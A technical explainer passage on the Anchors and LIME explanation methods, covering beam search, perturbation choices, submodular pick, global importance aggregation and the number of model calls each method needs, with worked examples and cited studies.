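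Choosing ten rules at once requires a small change to KL-LUCB. It now compares whichever of the ten leaders has the lowest lower bound with whichever other candidate has the highest upper bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the worst of the chosen rules is then at most $\varepsilon$ less precise than the worst of the true top ten.

Extending a rule can't increase its coverage, so if a rule covers less than the best anchor, its extensions will too, and Anchors can safely discard it. Estimating coverage also takes little computation, since it depends only on whether the conditions hold in a copy and not on the model's output.

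For "This movie is not bad", a beam of ten is just wide enough to keep all five single words in the first step and all ten pairs in the second. The pair "not" and "bad" qualifies as an anchor with a coverage of 1/4. Every three-word rule has a coverage of only 1/8, so the search discards them all and stops.

A beam can still miss the best rule in a longer text. Suppose a review has 20 different words and the model again depends only on "not" and "bad". At the first step, all 20 words are tied and the beam keeps ten of them. The chance that these include at least one of the two relevant words is 76%, compared with 10% for greedy search. If at least one is kept, the right pair stands out at the second step. If both are dropped, every later rule contains at least one unnecessary word.

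An exhaustive search would not have this weakness. In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) studied a version of Anchors for text that checks every rule, and proved that its anchors never contain a word the classifier ignores. Their proofs cover classifiers that use weighted word counts. In their experiments, the exhaustive version and the released software gave very similar results, so exact ties like the one above may be uncommon with real classifiers.

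Ribeiro and colleagues did not test how much the results depend on $B$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. They call the values they chose reasonable and report that each explanation took from a few seconds to a few minutes.

### What replaces the rest of the input

A rule's precision depends on how Anchors replaces the parts of the input that the rule doesn't fix. Ribeiro and colleagues use a different perturbation distribution for each kind of data.

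For text, Anchors makes altered copies of the original by substituting similar words. The copies have the same length as the original and are usually grammatical, though some are odd. In the paper's experiments, altered copies of the question "What animal is featured in this picture?" included "What floor is featured in this picture?" and "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

For tables, Anchors keeps the values of the columns named in the rule and copies all the others from a single row of a validation dataset. This avoids unrealistic combinations among the copied values, which LIME can create because it draws each column separately. A copied value can still be unrealistic alongside a fixed one, for example when a rule fixes the age at 20 and the copied row belongs to someone close to retirement.

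For images, Anchors keeps the patches named in the rule and covers the others with part of a different picture. *Nothing Else Matters* argues that this gives more robust explanations than hiding patches behind grey or dark areas, though it admits that the results look nothing like real photographs. In one example, the anchor for the Inception network's prediction of "beagle" consisted of several patches of the dog. The network was still more than 90% confident in "beagle" when the rest of the picture showed a scene underwater or in the sky, or gave the dog a human body. The workshop paper reports a similar result for a zebra, which the network recognised without four legs or even a head.

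These copies don't look like real photographs, so a precision of 0.95 on them is a poor guide to how often the network would be right about real beagles. The copies are more useful for showing which parts of the image the network doesn't need for its prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues say that the image explanations gave some insight but can't be used to compare one image with another.

### How the software differs from the paper

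People who run Anchors on text usually get a different method from the one in the paper, which replaces words with similar words. The code that Ribeiro released doesn't include that option. According to Lopardo and colleagues, who examined the code, by default each word outside the rule has a 50% chance of being replaced with the token "UNK", short for "unknown". Users can instead have BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, supply the replacements.

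A sentence full of "UNK" is meaningless, and classifiers may react to it differently than to normal text. This can change the explanation. Seldon's *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment*, a tutorial for another implementation, explains why a classifier rated a review of a "visually flashy" film as negative. When the tutorial replaces words with similar words instead of "UNK", the anchor needs more words to guarantee the same prediction.

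Anchors chooses at random whether to keep the word at each position in the text, independently of the other positions, whereas LIME by default removes a word everywhere it occurs. If "great" appears twice in a review, a copy made by Anchors may keep one occurrence and lose the other, and an anchor may contain only one of them.

Lopardo and colleagues report a second departure, which is that the default code looks for the shortest rule that is precise enough, as the workshop paper did, rather than the one with the largest coverage. They explain that coverage can take a lot of computation and that users often have no collection of texts on which to measure it.

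When coin flips decide which words are altered and coverage is measured on the altered copies, a rule that requires $k$ word positions has a coverage of exactly $1/2^k$, so the shortest rule also has the largest coverage. On real texts, a longer rule can have larger coverage than a shorter one. In an example from Lopardo and colleagues, the anchor for a positive restaurant review consists of "great", "not", "bad" and "fine". It has a precision of 0.97, and 12% of the reviews in the collection contain all four words. On the altered copies, any four-word rule would have a coverage of about 6%, however common its words were.

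Alibi, an open-source library from the company Seldon, contains a separate implementation. Its defaults for text, which Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_text* lists, are looser than the paper's settings:

| Setting | Ribeiro and colleagues | Seldon, text |
|---|---|---|
| Precision threshold $\tau$ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance of error $\delta$ | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | 0.1 | 0.15 |
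| Rules kept at each step $B$ | 10 | 1 |
| Replacement for a word | similar word, same part of speech | "UNK", with probability 0.5 |
| When the search ends | when no candidate has larger coverage | at the first anchor |

Alibi calls the tolerance "tau", which is the paper's name for the precision threshold. Setting Alibi's tau to the paper's value of 0.95 would therefore make the search accept almost any candidate. Seldon's *alibi.explainers package* gives the same numbers for images, but the image search continues after it has found an anchor.

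The default search is greedy because it keeps only one rule at each step, which makes it vulnerable to ties like the one in "not bad". Users can avoid this by keeping more rules at each step, but the search then needs more model calls.

Seldon's source code also relaxes the definition of an anchor. It accepts a rule if the estimated precision is at least $\tau$ and the lower bound is above $\tau-0.05$. A user who asks for a precision of 0.95, the usual threshold, therefore gets a rule with an estimated precision of at least 0.95 and a lower bound above 0.90.

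Before adding any conditions, the code checks whether the empty rule already qualifies. It does if the model gives nearly every altered copy of the input the same class, and the explanation then contains no conditions. An empty explanation is correct in this case because no particular part of the input is needed to keep the prediction the same under those changes.

The opposite can happen with tables, where no rule may be precise enough. Seldon's *anchor tabular* attributes this to dividing numerical columns into ranges. Even when a rule names every column, the values can still vary within the ranges, which can change the model's prediction. According to the paper, a rule that matches the input exactly always qualifies, but a rule made of ranges can't match it exactly. When no rule meets the threshold, Alibi returns the best one it has found and warns that it falls short.

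### Rules for incomes, rearrests and loans

Ribeiro and colleagues trained models on three tables of personal data and used Anchors to explain some of the models' predictions. Each model had 400 gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees trained one after another to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The first model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the second whether a released prisoner will be rearrested, and the third whether a loan will be paid late or default.

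| Model | Conditions | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Income | no capital gain or loss, never married | $50,000 or less |
| Income | country is US, married, works more than 45 hours a week | more than $50,000 |
| Rearrest | no priors, no prison violations, crime not against property | not rearrested |
| Rearrest | male, black, 1 to 5 priors, not married, crime not against property | rearrested |
| Loan | FICO credit score of 649 or less | bad loan |
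| Loan | FICO score from 649 to 699, loan of $5,400 to $10,000 | good loan |

The loan rules are the easiest to interpret. A very low credit score is enough for the model to predict a bad loan, whatever else the application contains. For scores in the middle range, the amount of the loan matters too.

Both rearrest rules include the condition "crime not against property", although they lead to opposite predictions. Unlike a LIME weight, a condition in an anchor does not by itself count for or against a prediction.

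Ribeiro and colleagues conclude from the second rearrest rule that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions, because race and gender feature prominently. The rule is good evidence for this. If "black" were unnecessary, the rule without it would apply to more people, and an exact search would have returned that rule instead. But beam search is not exact, and a condition may also enter a rule because it raises the precision slightly, say from 0.94 to 0.95. The anchor therefore doesn't show how much race affects the prediction. A more direct test would change only the race in the records that satisfy the other conditions and count how many predictions change.

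### Rules for words, translations and questions

The conditions in an anchor don't have to be words or column values. Ribeiro and colleagues explained the output of a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, and included the labels of neighbouring words among the conditions. For the word "play", one condition was enough in each of three sentences:

- In "I want to play ball", the previous word is a particle, so "play" is a verb.
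- In "I went to a play yesterday", the previous word is a determiner, so "play" is a noun.
- In "I play ball on Mondays", the previous word is a pronoun, so "play" is a verb.

These are reasonable patterns of English grammar. Anchors works well here because a good tagger may be complicated as a whole but usually follows a simple pattern for any one word.

A translation is harder to explain because the output is a sentence rather than a class. Ribeiro and colleagues turned it into a yes-or-no question by asking whether a given word appears in the translation. In Portuguese, the word for "this" depends on the gender of the noun it refers to. For "This is the question we must address", the words "This", "is" and "question" were enough to make the system use the feminine form "Esta". When "problem" replaced "question", the system used the masculine "Este", and the anchor included "problem". The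 anchors suggest that the system had learned to match the gender of the noun.

The last example exposed a fault in a visual question-answering model, which takes a picture and a question about it. Shown a picture of a dog and asked "What animal is featured in this picture?", the model answered "dog". The anchor was the single word "What". The model gave the same answer when the altered question asked about a floor or a toenail, so its first answer did not show that it understood the question. *Nothing Else Matters* had reported the same kind of behaviour with another picture, where "What" was enough for the answer "banana" and "many" was enough for "2".

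The rule holds for questions like the altered copies, which keep the length and sentence structure of the original, but not for every question that contains "What". Given the same picture and the question "What color is the wall?", the same model output "white".

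## How does submodular pick choose explanations that stand for the whole model?

The anchor "What" exposed a fault in a visual question-answering model, but only because someone asked for an explanation of that answer. Someone deciding whether to install a model needs to see several explanations, but LIME or Anchors can produce one for every input in a large collection. Ribeiro and colleagues call the number of explanations a person is willing to read the budget, $B$, and the task is to choose which $B$ explanations to show.

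By 2016, tools for browsing a model's predictions already helped people choose which inputs to inspect. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the choice should also depend on the explanations. For instance, a model may classify two messages on different subjects based on the word "Posting", and a reader learns little from seeing both.

*Submodular pick* (SP) searches for a small set of explanations that covers as much as possible with little repetition. SP-LIME applies it to LIME's weights and SP-Anchor to rules. The two versions differ in what the set is meant to cover.

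### Scoring a set of explanations

SP-LIME first runs LIME on every input in the collection, which takes up almost all of its computation. It stores the results in a matrix $W$ with a row for each input and a column for each feature. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the absolute value of feature $j$'s weight in the explanation of input $i$, or 0 if the explanation omits the feature.

Each feature then gets an importance for the whole collection:

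$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_{ij}}$$

A feature has high importance if it appears in many explanations or has large weights in a few. The square root keeps the features in the same order but narrows the gaps between them, so a feature with four times the total weight of another has only twice its importance.

The *feature coverage* of a set $V$ of explanations is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of them:

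$$c(V,W,I)=\sum_{j=1}^{d'}\mathbf{1}_{[\exists i\in V:\,W_{ij}>0]}\,I_j$$

Here $d'$ is the number of features. Each feature counts once, however many of the chosen explanations contain it.

Finding the set of $B$ explanations with the largest feature coverage is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. There are about $1.4\times10^{15}$ ways to choose six explanations from 1,000. SP-LIME therefore selects greedily. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the explanation that increases feature coverage the most, until it has $B$ explanations.

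### Four texts and a budget of two

Suppose LIME has explained four texts, every weight is 0 or 1, and a reader will look at two explanations. Feature $b$ appears in three explanations, so its importance is $\sqrt3\approx1.73$. Feature $c$ appears in two, so its importance is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. Features $a$, $d$ and $e$ each appear in one and have an importance of 1.

| Text | Features in its explanation | Gain at the first step | Gain after choosing text 2 |
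|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a$, $b$ | 2.73 | 1 |
| 2 | $b$, $c$ | 3.15 | already chosen |
| 3 | $b$, $c$ | 3.15 | 0 |
| 4 | $d$, $e$ | 2 | 2 |

Texts 2 and 3 tie for the largest gain at the first step, and SP-LIME picks one of them, say text 2. Text 3 then adds nothing, because the reader has already seen both of its features. SP-LIME picks text 4 next because it now adds the most, although it had the smallest gain at the start. Together, texts 2 and 4 cover every feature except $a$, for 5.15 of a total importance of 6.15. Picking the two explanations with the highest individual scores would give texts 2 and 3, which together cover 3.15.

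The gain from text 1 falls from 2.73 to 1 once the set contains $b$. A function with this property of diminishing gains is called *submodular*. Formally, if $V$ is a subset of a larger set $V'$ and explanation $i$ is in neither, then:

$$c(V\cup\{i\})-c(V)\;\ge\;c(V'\cup\{i\})-c(V')$$

Feature coverage is submodular because an explanation adds only the importance of features that the set doesn't yet cover. As the set grows, fewer features remain uncovered, so the same explanation adds the same amount or less.

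### What the guarantee promises

When a function is submodular and never falls as the set grows, greedy selection achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value for a set of the same size. The bound is slightly higher for small sets. In *ExplainReduce*, a method for condensing many local explanations into a few, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) give it as $1-((k-1)/k)^k$ for $k$ explanations, which is 75% for two and 67% for five.

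Greedy selection can fall short of the best set when one explanation overlaps with two others. Suppose three explanations contain $\{a,b,c\}$, $\{d,e,f\}$ and $\{b,c,d,e\}$, again with weights of 0 or 1. SP-LIME picks the third first because its coverage is highest, at 5.66. Either of the others then adds only 1, for a total of 6.66. The first two together would cover all six features, for a total of 7.66, so greedy selection reaches 87% of the best value.

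Greedy selection usually does better than that. Seppäläinen and colleagues used it to choose five of 100 LIME explanations and compared the results with exact solutions. On average, it reached 97 to 99% of the best coverage on each of the four datasets in the comparison. They define coverage differently from Ribeiro and colleagues, but their measure is also submodular and they use the same greedy algorithm.

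The guarantee compares the chosen set with the best set of $B$ explanations, not with the whole model. If even the best six explanations cover only 20% of the total importance, a set that covers 13% satisfies the guarantee. The guarantee also takes the weights and importances as given, so it holds even if the explanations describe the model badly.

In the software, the guarantee usually applies only to a sample. By default, according to its documentation, the *lime package* explains 1,000 randomly drawn inputs and picks five explanations of up to ten features each. A user can have it explain the entire dataset instead. With the default, a kind of input that makes up 0.1% of a very large dataset has a 37% chance of being absent from the sample. If it is absent, no choice of explanations can show how the model treats it.

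### Tests against random pick

Ribeiro and colleagues compared submodular pick with *random pick* (RP), which shows explanations of randomly chosen inputs, in three experiments.

One experiment simulated a person choosing between two random forests that classify reviews of books or DVDs as positive or negative. The researchers added ten artificial features to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other, so it looked like weak evidence of a review's class. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of the reviews in both classes and was useless. The researchers then trained pairs of forests until they found two with validation accuracies within 0.1% of each other but test accuracies at least 5% apart, so validation accuracy could not identify the better forest.

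The simulated person looked at $B$ explanations and marked every artificial feature in them as untrustworthy. The person then counted the validation predictions that depended on the marked features and chose the forest with fewer of them. Over 800 runs, SP-LIME led to the right choice more often than any other combination of explainer and pick. Its lead over RP-LIME was large when the person saw only a few explanations.

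This set-up favours submodular pick. The simulated person recognises an artificial feature the first time it appears, so success depends heavily on how many different features the explanations contain, which is close to what feature coverage measures. Real people may overlook a suspicious word or distrust a harmless one.

The second experiment therefore used workers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. They compared the original newsgroups classifier with the cleaned version, which was more accurate on web pages (69.0% against 57.3%) but less accurate on held-out posts. Each worker saw the two classifiers' explanations of six documents side by side, with up to six words per explanation, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. The researchers changed the greedy step to alternate between the two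 classifiers' explanations.

Each setting had 100 workers. Most chose the better classifier even under random pick, and the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports a share of 75% for LIME in that setting. Submodular pick raised the share considerably. It also helped with explanations from a simpler method, which removes the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changes.

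Random pick may have done so well because the classifier's shortcuts were common. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training posts, so six posts drawn at random have a 77% chance of including at least one with the word. Choosing explanations carefully should matter more for a shortcut that affects one post in a hundred.

In the third experiment, workers tried to repair the worse classifier by deleting words. Each looked at ten explanations of up to ten words and marked the words that seemed irrelevant to the subject. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words and showed the new explanations to other workers:

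1. Ten workers each cleaned the original classifier, which gave ten new classifiers.
2. Five workers cleaned each of these, which gave 50.
3. Five workers cleaned each of the 50, which gave 250.

The researchers measured accuracy on web pages the workers never saw. Accuracy rose under both kinds of pick, but more under submodular pick. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier needed just under 11 minutes of human work.

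By the end, workers had removed an average of 200 words under submodular pick and 157 under random pick. Three rounds of ten explanations with ten words each can show at most 300 different words, and random pick probably repeated common words more often. The workers also largely agreed on which words to remove. Of the 200 words removed under submodular pick, 174 were selected by at least half of the workers and 68 by all of them.

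These results are good evidence that submodular pick beats a random choice when the problem is a set of misleading words. They don't show that it beats other sensible methods, since random pick was the only alternative tested. For the repair task, the researchers could have tried a list of the 100 most important words without any documents.

### Rules that cover inputs

SP-Anchor covers inputs instead of features. According to the Anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues select the anchors that together apply to as many instances in the validation set as possible. For a set $R$ of at most $K$ rules and $n$ validation inputs, the aim can be written as:

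$$\max_{|R|\le K}\ \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{x:\ A(x)=1\ \text{for some}\ A\in R\}\bigr|$$

Suppose a table lists 100 people and we want to pick two of three rules. The first rule covers 30 people. The second covers 25, but 20 of them are already covered by the first. The third covers 12 people whom neither of the other rules covers. Greedy selection picks the first and third rules, which together cover 42 people, while the two broadest rules would cover only 35. Each new rule adds only the people whom no earlier rule covers, so this objective is also submodular and the same guarantee applies.

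Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-Anchor with simulated users on unseen data, using the income and rearrest models. For the rearrest model, a single anchor applied to 4.8% of the test cases on average. Ten anchors chosen by SP-Anchor applied to about 50%.

Most of that increase comes from showing ten rules rather than one. Ten average anchors would cover 48% of test cases if they never overlapped, and about 39% if they overlapped at random. The chosen rules reach 50%, so either they overlap very little or some of them are much broader than average. The other half of the test cases satisfy none of the ten rules, and a careful reader would have to answer "I don't know" for them.

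The researchers also compared Anchors' rules with LIME's weights at equal precision. Neither method was clearly ahead when explanations were chosen at random, but anchors covered more test cases when submodular pick was used. To keep precision equal, the researchers gave LIME an advantage by using the test data to tune how confident a LIME explanation had to be before the simulated user relied on it.

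### What feature coverage leaves out

SP-LIME takes the absolute value of each weight, so it doesn't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. The word "not", for example, may have a positive weight in a sentence containing "not bad" and a negative weight in one containing "not good". Once SP-LIME has chosen the first sentence, it counts "not" as covered, so showing the opposite effect in the second sentence adds nothing to the coverage score, although a reader needs to see both.

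Submodular pick uses the size of a weight only to calculate a feature's importance. An explanation that gives "Posting" a weight of 0.01 covers the word just as fully as one that gives it 0.3, although the second would show the problem far more clearly. Feature coverage also does not account for how well each surrogate fits, so an explanation with an $R^2$ of 0.18 is as eligible as one that reproduces the black box almost exactly. The method does not balance the predicted classes either, so all the chosen examples could come from one class.

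When a table has few columns, a single explanation may cover all of them. This can happen with ten columns if each counts as one feature and an explanation can list ten features. Every later explanation then adds no coverage, so the choice among them is arbitrary. Counting each value range as a separate feature avoids this, because people in different age or income ranges then have different features.

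SP-LIME has no ready-made version for images. Adding up a column of weights works for a word like "Posting", which means the same thing in every message, but it is meaningless for image patches, because the twelfth patch of one photograph has nothing to do with the twelfth patch of another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest comparing patches by properties such as their colour histograms, which record how much of each colour a patch contains, but they left this for future work.

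The original objective can also apply to other kinds of data if their features have a fixed meaning. *GraphLIME* (2020) adapts LIME to graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them. It selects explanations with the same combination of importance and coverage.

### When frequent words look important

Some researchers use the importance score $I_j$ without selecting any explanations. *Exploring Hybrid and Ensemble Models for Multiclass Prediction of Mental Health Status* (2022) uses it to rank eight groups of features in a model that predicts six mental health conditions from social media posts. One explanation could cover all eight groups, so the selection step would have been of little use.

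This use of $I_j$ assumes that it measures how much a feature matters to the whole model, but the sum inside the square root grows with every explanation that contains the feature. A word with a weight of 0.01 in each of 1,000 explanations has an importance of 3.16, while a word with a weight of 0.5 in each of ten explanations has an importance of only 2.24. The second word ranks lower even though it strongly affects those ten predictions and the first word's weights may be only noise.

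In *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) tested whether this is a problem in practice. They trained one neural network to classify 3,000 sentences from reviews as positive or negative, and another to sort newsgroup posts into all 20 subjects. They ranked the words by $I_j$, removed the highest-ranked words from each document one at a time, and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. If the ranking is good, the probability should fall steeply at first.

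Removing words in order of $I_j$ lowered the probability only slightly more than removing random words, and the first few removals lowered it no more than random ones. For newsgroups such as hockey and space, the score picked out relevant words, but in many classes it also gave high ranks to common words and punctuation marks.

They proposed two replacements. One is the average absolute weight of a word over the explanations in which it appears, so a word no longer scores higher just for appearing often. The other multiplies $I_j$ by a factor between 0 and 1 based on entropy, a standard measure of spread. The factor is high if the word's importance is concentrated in one class and low if it is spread over many.

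Both rankings beat $I_j$ in both tests. The average did slightly better on the reviews, which have only two classes. The class-based score did better on the newsgroups, probably because a word such as "orbit" can be decisive for one subject and irrelevant to the other 19, which lowers its average.

*NormLime* (2019) proposes another kind of average, which accounts for a feature's importance within each local explanation. This makes sense because a weight of 0.1 means more in an explanation where all the others are tiny than in one where several exceed 0.3. The paper describes SP-LIME's score as the square root of the sum of squared weights, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues don't square the absolute weights before adding them. The two formulas agree when every weight is 0 or 1, but otherwise squaring favours features with a few large weights. The results of a comparison with SP-LIME may therefore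 depend on which formula the researchers used.

Averages have a weakness too, because a word that matters only once can top the list. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, encountered this problem when they combined anchors from thousands of short texts. They treated each word in each text as a possible one-word anchor, and counted how often the word was an anchor ($A^+$) and how often it was not ($A^-$).

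They then assumed a simple random process behind these counts. Words that are anchors usually come from a distribution of truly influential words, but some are mistakes and come from the same distribution as all the other words. The parameter $\alpha$ is the probability that an anchor is genuine. With the researchers' setting of $\alpha=0.5$, the estimated score of a word $w$ before a final smoothing step, which does not change the order, is:

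$$\tilde q(w)=2\,\frac{A^+(w)}{\sum_{w'}A^+(w')}-\frac{A^-(w)}{\sum_{w'}A^-(w')}$$

This is twice the word's share of all anchors minus its share of all non-anchors, counting only texts that the model puts in the class of interest. The following invented counts, from a collection with 10,000 anchors and 200,000 non-anchors, show how this score differs from the others.

| Word | Times an anchor | Times not an anchor | Square root of anchor count | Average | Probabilistic score |
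|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 200 | 12,000 | 14.1 | 0.02 | −0.020 |
| broke | 100 | 200 | 10.0 | 0.33 | 0.019 |
| tipping | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.0002 |

The square root ranks "the" first because that word is common, and the average ranks "tipping" first because it was an anchor the only time it appeared. The probabilistic score ranks "broke" first.

Mor and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. In one class of toy reviews, the top ten words by square root included "it", "the", "to", "this" and "was". Ranking by the average produced rare words such as "tipping", "mouths" and "files". Ranking by the probabilistic score produced words such as "disappointment", "broke", "small" and "waste", although "it" still made the list.

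To check that such words influence the model, they added short sentences to texts from the opposite class. Adding "It is just a small item" to toy reviews lowered the classifier's accuracy by 60%, compared with 8% when "usual" replaced "small".

### Two studies that disagree about averaging

Mor and colleagues also measured how far the probability of a class fell when they removed its top 20 words, using two collections of tweets and two of product reviews. The probability consistently fell most steeply at first when they ranked words by the probabilistic score. The square root and the class-based score came close, and the plain average was the worst of the four. Van der Linden and colleagues had found the average much better than the square root.

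A difference between the two tests probably explains much of this. Van der Linden and colleagues removed the highest-ranked words of each document, so every document lost some words, and removing a rare but decisive word affected the result for the document where it occurred. Mor and colleagues removed the same 20 words from the whole collection. If those words are rare, most documents stay unchanged and the average fall is small. One study also used LIME weights as explanations, while the other used one-word anchors.

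So averaging helps show which words matter where they occur, but it is a poor way to list the few words that matter often. Tools that offer such summaries don't always make this distinction. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues point out that many of these tools average the absolute local scores over the training data, although the methods that produce those scores were not designed to describe a model globally.

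Both studies evaluated rankings of words and did not use the new scores to select explanations. The scores could be used for selection, because feature coverage remains submodular with any non-negative importances. Replacing $I_j$ could stop SP-LIME from choosing a text for its common words, but whether this would help people judge a model is an open question.

Mor and colleagues also worked on speed. Running the released Anchors code on 10,000 documents took them almost two days, and improvements to the code reduced this to a little over an hour. They then made several further changes:

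- They kept a provisional list of top words while working through the documents, and skipped any word that could no longer reach the list. This saved 30 to 40% of the running time.
- They considered 50 possible replacements for each hidden word instead of 500.
- They accepted less certainty about each anchor by raising $\delta$, and lowered the precision threshold for words that had often been anchors before.
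- They left out very common function words and words that occurred fewer than five times.

Together, these changes made the computation up to 30 times faster. The final lists shared around 80% of their words with those from the full computation, and in most cases their quality was slightly lower. Raising $\delta$ usually improved both the results and the speed. An error in one anchor matters less here than it would to someone reading a single explanation, because each word's score combines many anchors.

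### Choosing weights by what they predict

SP-Anchor measures how many inputs its rules apply to. *ExplainReduce* applies a similar idea to explanations made of weights, treating each local explanation as a small model that can make predictions for other inputs. An explanation covers an input if its prediction there is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the black box's output. Seppäläinen and colleagues recommend a version that gives equal weight to the share of inputs covered and the reduction in average error. It selects explanations with the same greedy algorithm as SP-LIME.

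In tests on twelve datasets, *ExplainReduce* generated 500 local explanations for each black box and reduced them to a handful. Five explanations often imitated the black box on new data as accurately as the full set, and sometimes more accurately. *ExplainReduce* never had higher error than SP-LIME, and both finished the selection in seconds. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (2020) proposed a more exact optimization for classifiers, but it took hundreds or thousands of seconds in the same tests.

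SP-LIME is not designed to minimize error, so it unsurprisingly has more error than a method that is. The comparison shows that explanations can contain most of the important features and still be of little use for predicting the model's other outputs. It did not involve human readers, who might still find a misleading word more quickly in explanations chosen for their variety.

With five linear formulas, it is also unclear which one applies to a new input. Seppäläinen and colleagues use a computer to assign each new input the formula of the most similar training example, but a person would have to find that example by eye. On the income data, using several formulas helped little even when a computer assigned them. A single linear formula for the whole model had a lower average error on new data than the full set of local explanations, although it was within the tolerance for only about 60%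 of the cases.

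## How many model calls do the methods need?

Submodular pick can begin only after LIME or Anchors has explained every input in the collection, so the computation needed to explain a whole model depends on how much each explanation needs. Nearly all of that computation is model calls. LIME makes the same number of calls for every input. Anchors keeps calling the model until it has enough evidence for a rule, so it may need a few hundred calls for one sentence and many thousands for another.

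### A fixed number for LIME

LIME calls the model once for each altered copy, so $N$ copies need $N$ calls, however many features the explanation lists. If the model returns the probabilities of all its classes at once, LIME can explain a second or third class without more calls by fitting a new formula to the outputs it already has.

Ribeiro and colleagues used $N=15{,}000$ in LIME's experiments with simulated users and $N=5{,}000$ when they timed it. On a laptop in 2016, explaining one prediction took under three seconds for a random forest with 1,000 trees and about ten minutes for the Inception image network. Hardware is much faster now, but the difference still shows that most of LIME's running time is spent running the model. The forest needed about 0.6 milliseconds per call, and Inception needed about 0.12 seconds if the image explanation also used 5,000 copies.

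SP-LIME multiplies the number of calls by the number of inputs. Explaining 1,000 texts with 5,000 copies each takes five million calls. The selection step needs no more calls because it uses only the stored weights. At 2016 speeds, the explanations would have taken about 50 minutes for the forest and about a week for 1,000 photographs.

For short texts, most of these calls are redundant. "This movie is not bad" has only 32 combinations of present and absent words, so 5,000 random copies include each combination about 160 times on average. A program that stored the model's earlier outputs would need at most 32 calls. Storing outputs saves few calls on longer texts, because random copies rarely repeat.

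LIME also has the practical advantage that it can generate all its copies in advance and send them to the model together, which suits graphics processors and online services. Anchors needs some of the model's outputs before it can select the next rule to test.

### How many copies are enough?

The weights LIME reports are estimates from a random sample of copies, and they settle down as the sample grows. Garreau and Mardaoui proved how large a sample is certain to be enough for images. For a model whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, $d$ patches and a kernel width of $\sigma$, the weights are within $\varepsilon$ of their final values with probability at least $1-\eta$ if, up to a constant factor:

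$$n\gtrsim \frac{d^{7}\,e^{4/\sigma^{2}}}{\varepsilon^{2}}\,\log\frac{8d}{\eta}$$

Halving the permitted error quadruples the required sample size, and doubling the number of patches multiplies it by more than 128. The earlier results for text and tables are essentially the same.

This formula calls for too many samples to be used in practice. For 72 patches, $d^7$ is about $10^{13}$, and at the package's width of 0.25 the exponential factor is about $6\times10^{27}$. The theorem gives a sufficient sample size, but far smaller samples may work just as well. It is useful because it proves that LIME's weights converge, so researchers can study the values they converge to.

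Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, looked for a way to reach the same final weights with fewer model calls. LIME draws many copies far from the original and then gives them little influence, which wastes the calls made on them. One version of GLIME samples close copies more often, by keeping each patch with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, and then counts every copy equally. Given unlimited samples, both procedures produce the same explanation.

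Tan and colleagues derived sufficient sample sizes for both. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they are:

$$\text{LIME: }\ \frac{d^{9}\,2^{8d}\,e^{8/\sigma^2}}{\varepsilon^{2}}\qquad\qquad \text{GLIME: }\ \frac{d^{5}\,e^{4/\sigma^2}}{\varepsilon^{2}}$$

They conclude that LIME needs exponentially more samples. The two formulas alone can't establish this, because each gives a number of samples that is sufficient but may not be necessary. Garreau and Mardaoui's bound for LIME without the ridge penalty has no term like $2^{8d}$.

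The penalty does matter when the proximities are tiny. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a copy of an image with half of its 20 patches hidden has a proximity of about $10^{-70}$. Errors on such copies count for almost nothing next to the penalty, which pushes all the weights towards zero. But the $10^{-70}$ figure combines the straight-line distance suggested in the LIME paper with a width of 0.25, which the package uses with cosine distance. The package's own formula gives the same copy a proximity of 0.50, so the problem should be much smaller with the package's default settings.

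In tests on 100 photographs, Tan and colleagues found that GLIME picked out a stable set of 20 top patches with 200 to 400 copies at a width of 0.25, whereas LIME's sets still varied widely with more than 2,000. This result is less impressive than it looks, because at that width GLIME's sampling formula hides a given patch only about once in nine million copies. Nearly all of the 400 copies would be identical to the original photograph, and a method that hardly changes its input will give stable answers. Comparisons at larger widths are more informative. At a width of 1, where GLIME keeps each patch 73% of the time, it still needed fewer copies than LIME for similar stability.

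Another approach is to use the samples drawn so far to determine when to stop. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) starts from the way Lasso chooses features, which is to add, at each step, the feature most strongly correlated with whatever the formula doesn't yet explain. If two features are nearly tied, a new random sample may reverse their order and change the explanation. For instance, when the same prediction was explained 100 times, with 1,000 copies per run and five features per explanation, only three features appeared in every explanation.

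S-LIME tests each choice before accepting it. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be the estimated correlations of the top two features, and let $v$ be the variance of the difference between their contributions in a single copy. The lead is large enough if:

$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2 > Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2v}{n}}$$

Here $Z_\alpha$ is the usual cut-off from the normal distribution, 1.645 for $\alpha=0.05$. The factor of 2 is there because the question is whether a second random sample would give the same order as the first, and both samples are noisy. If the test gives a p-value $p$ above $\alpha$, S-LIME estimates the sample it needs as:

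$$n'=n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2$$

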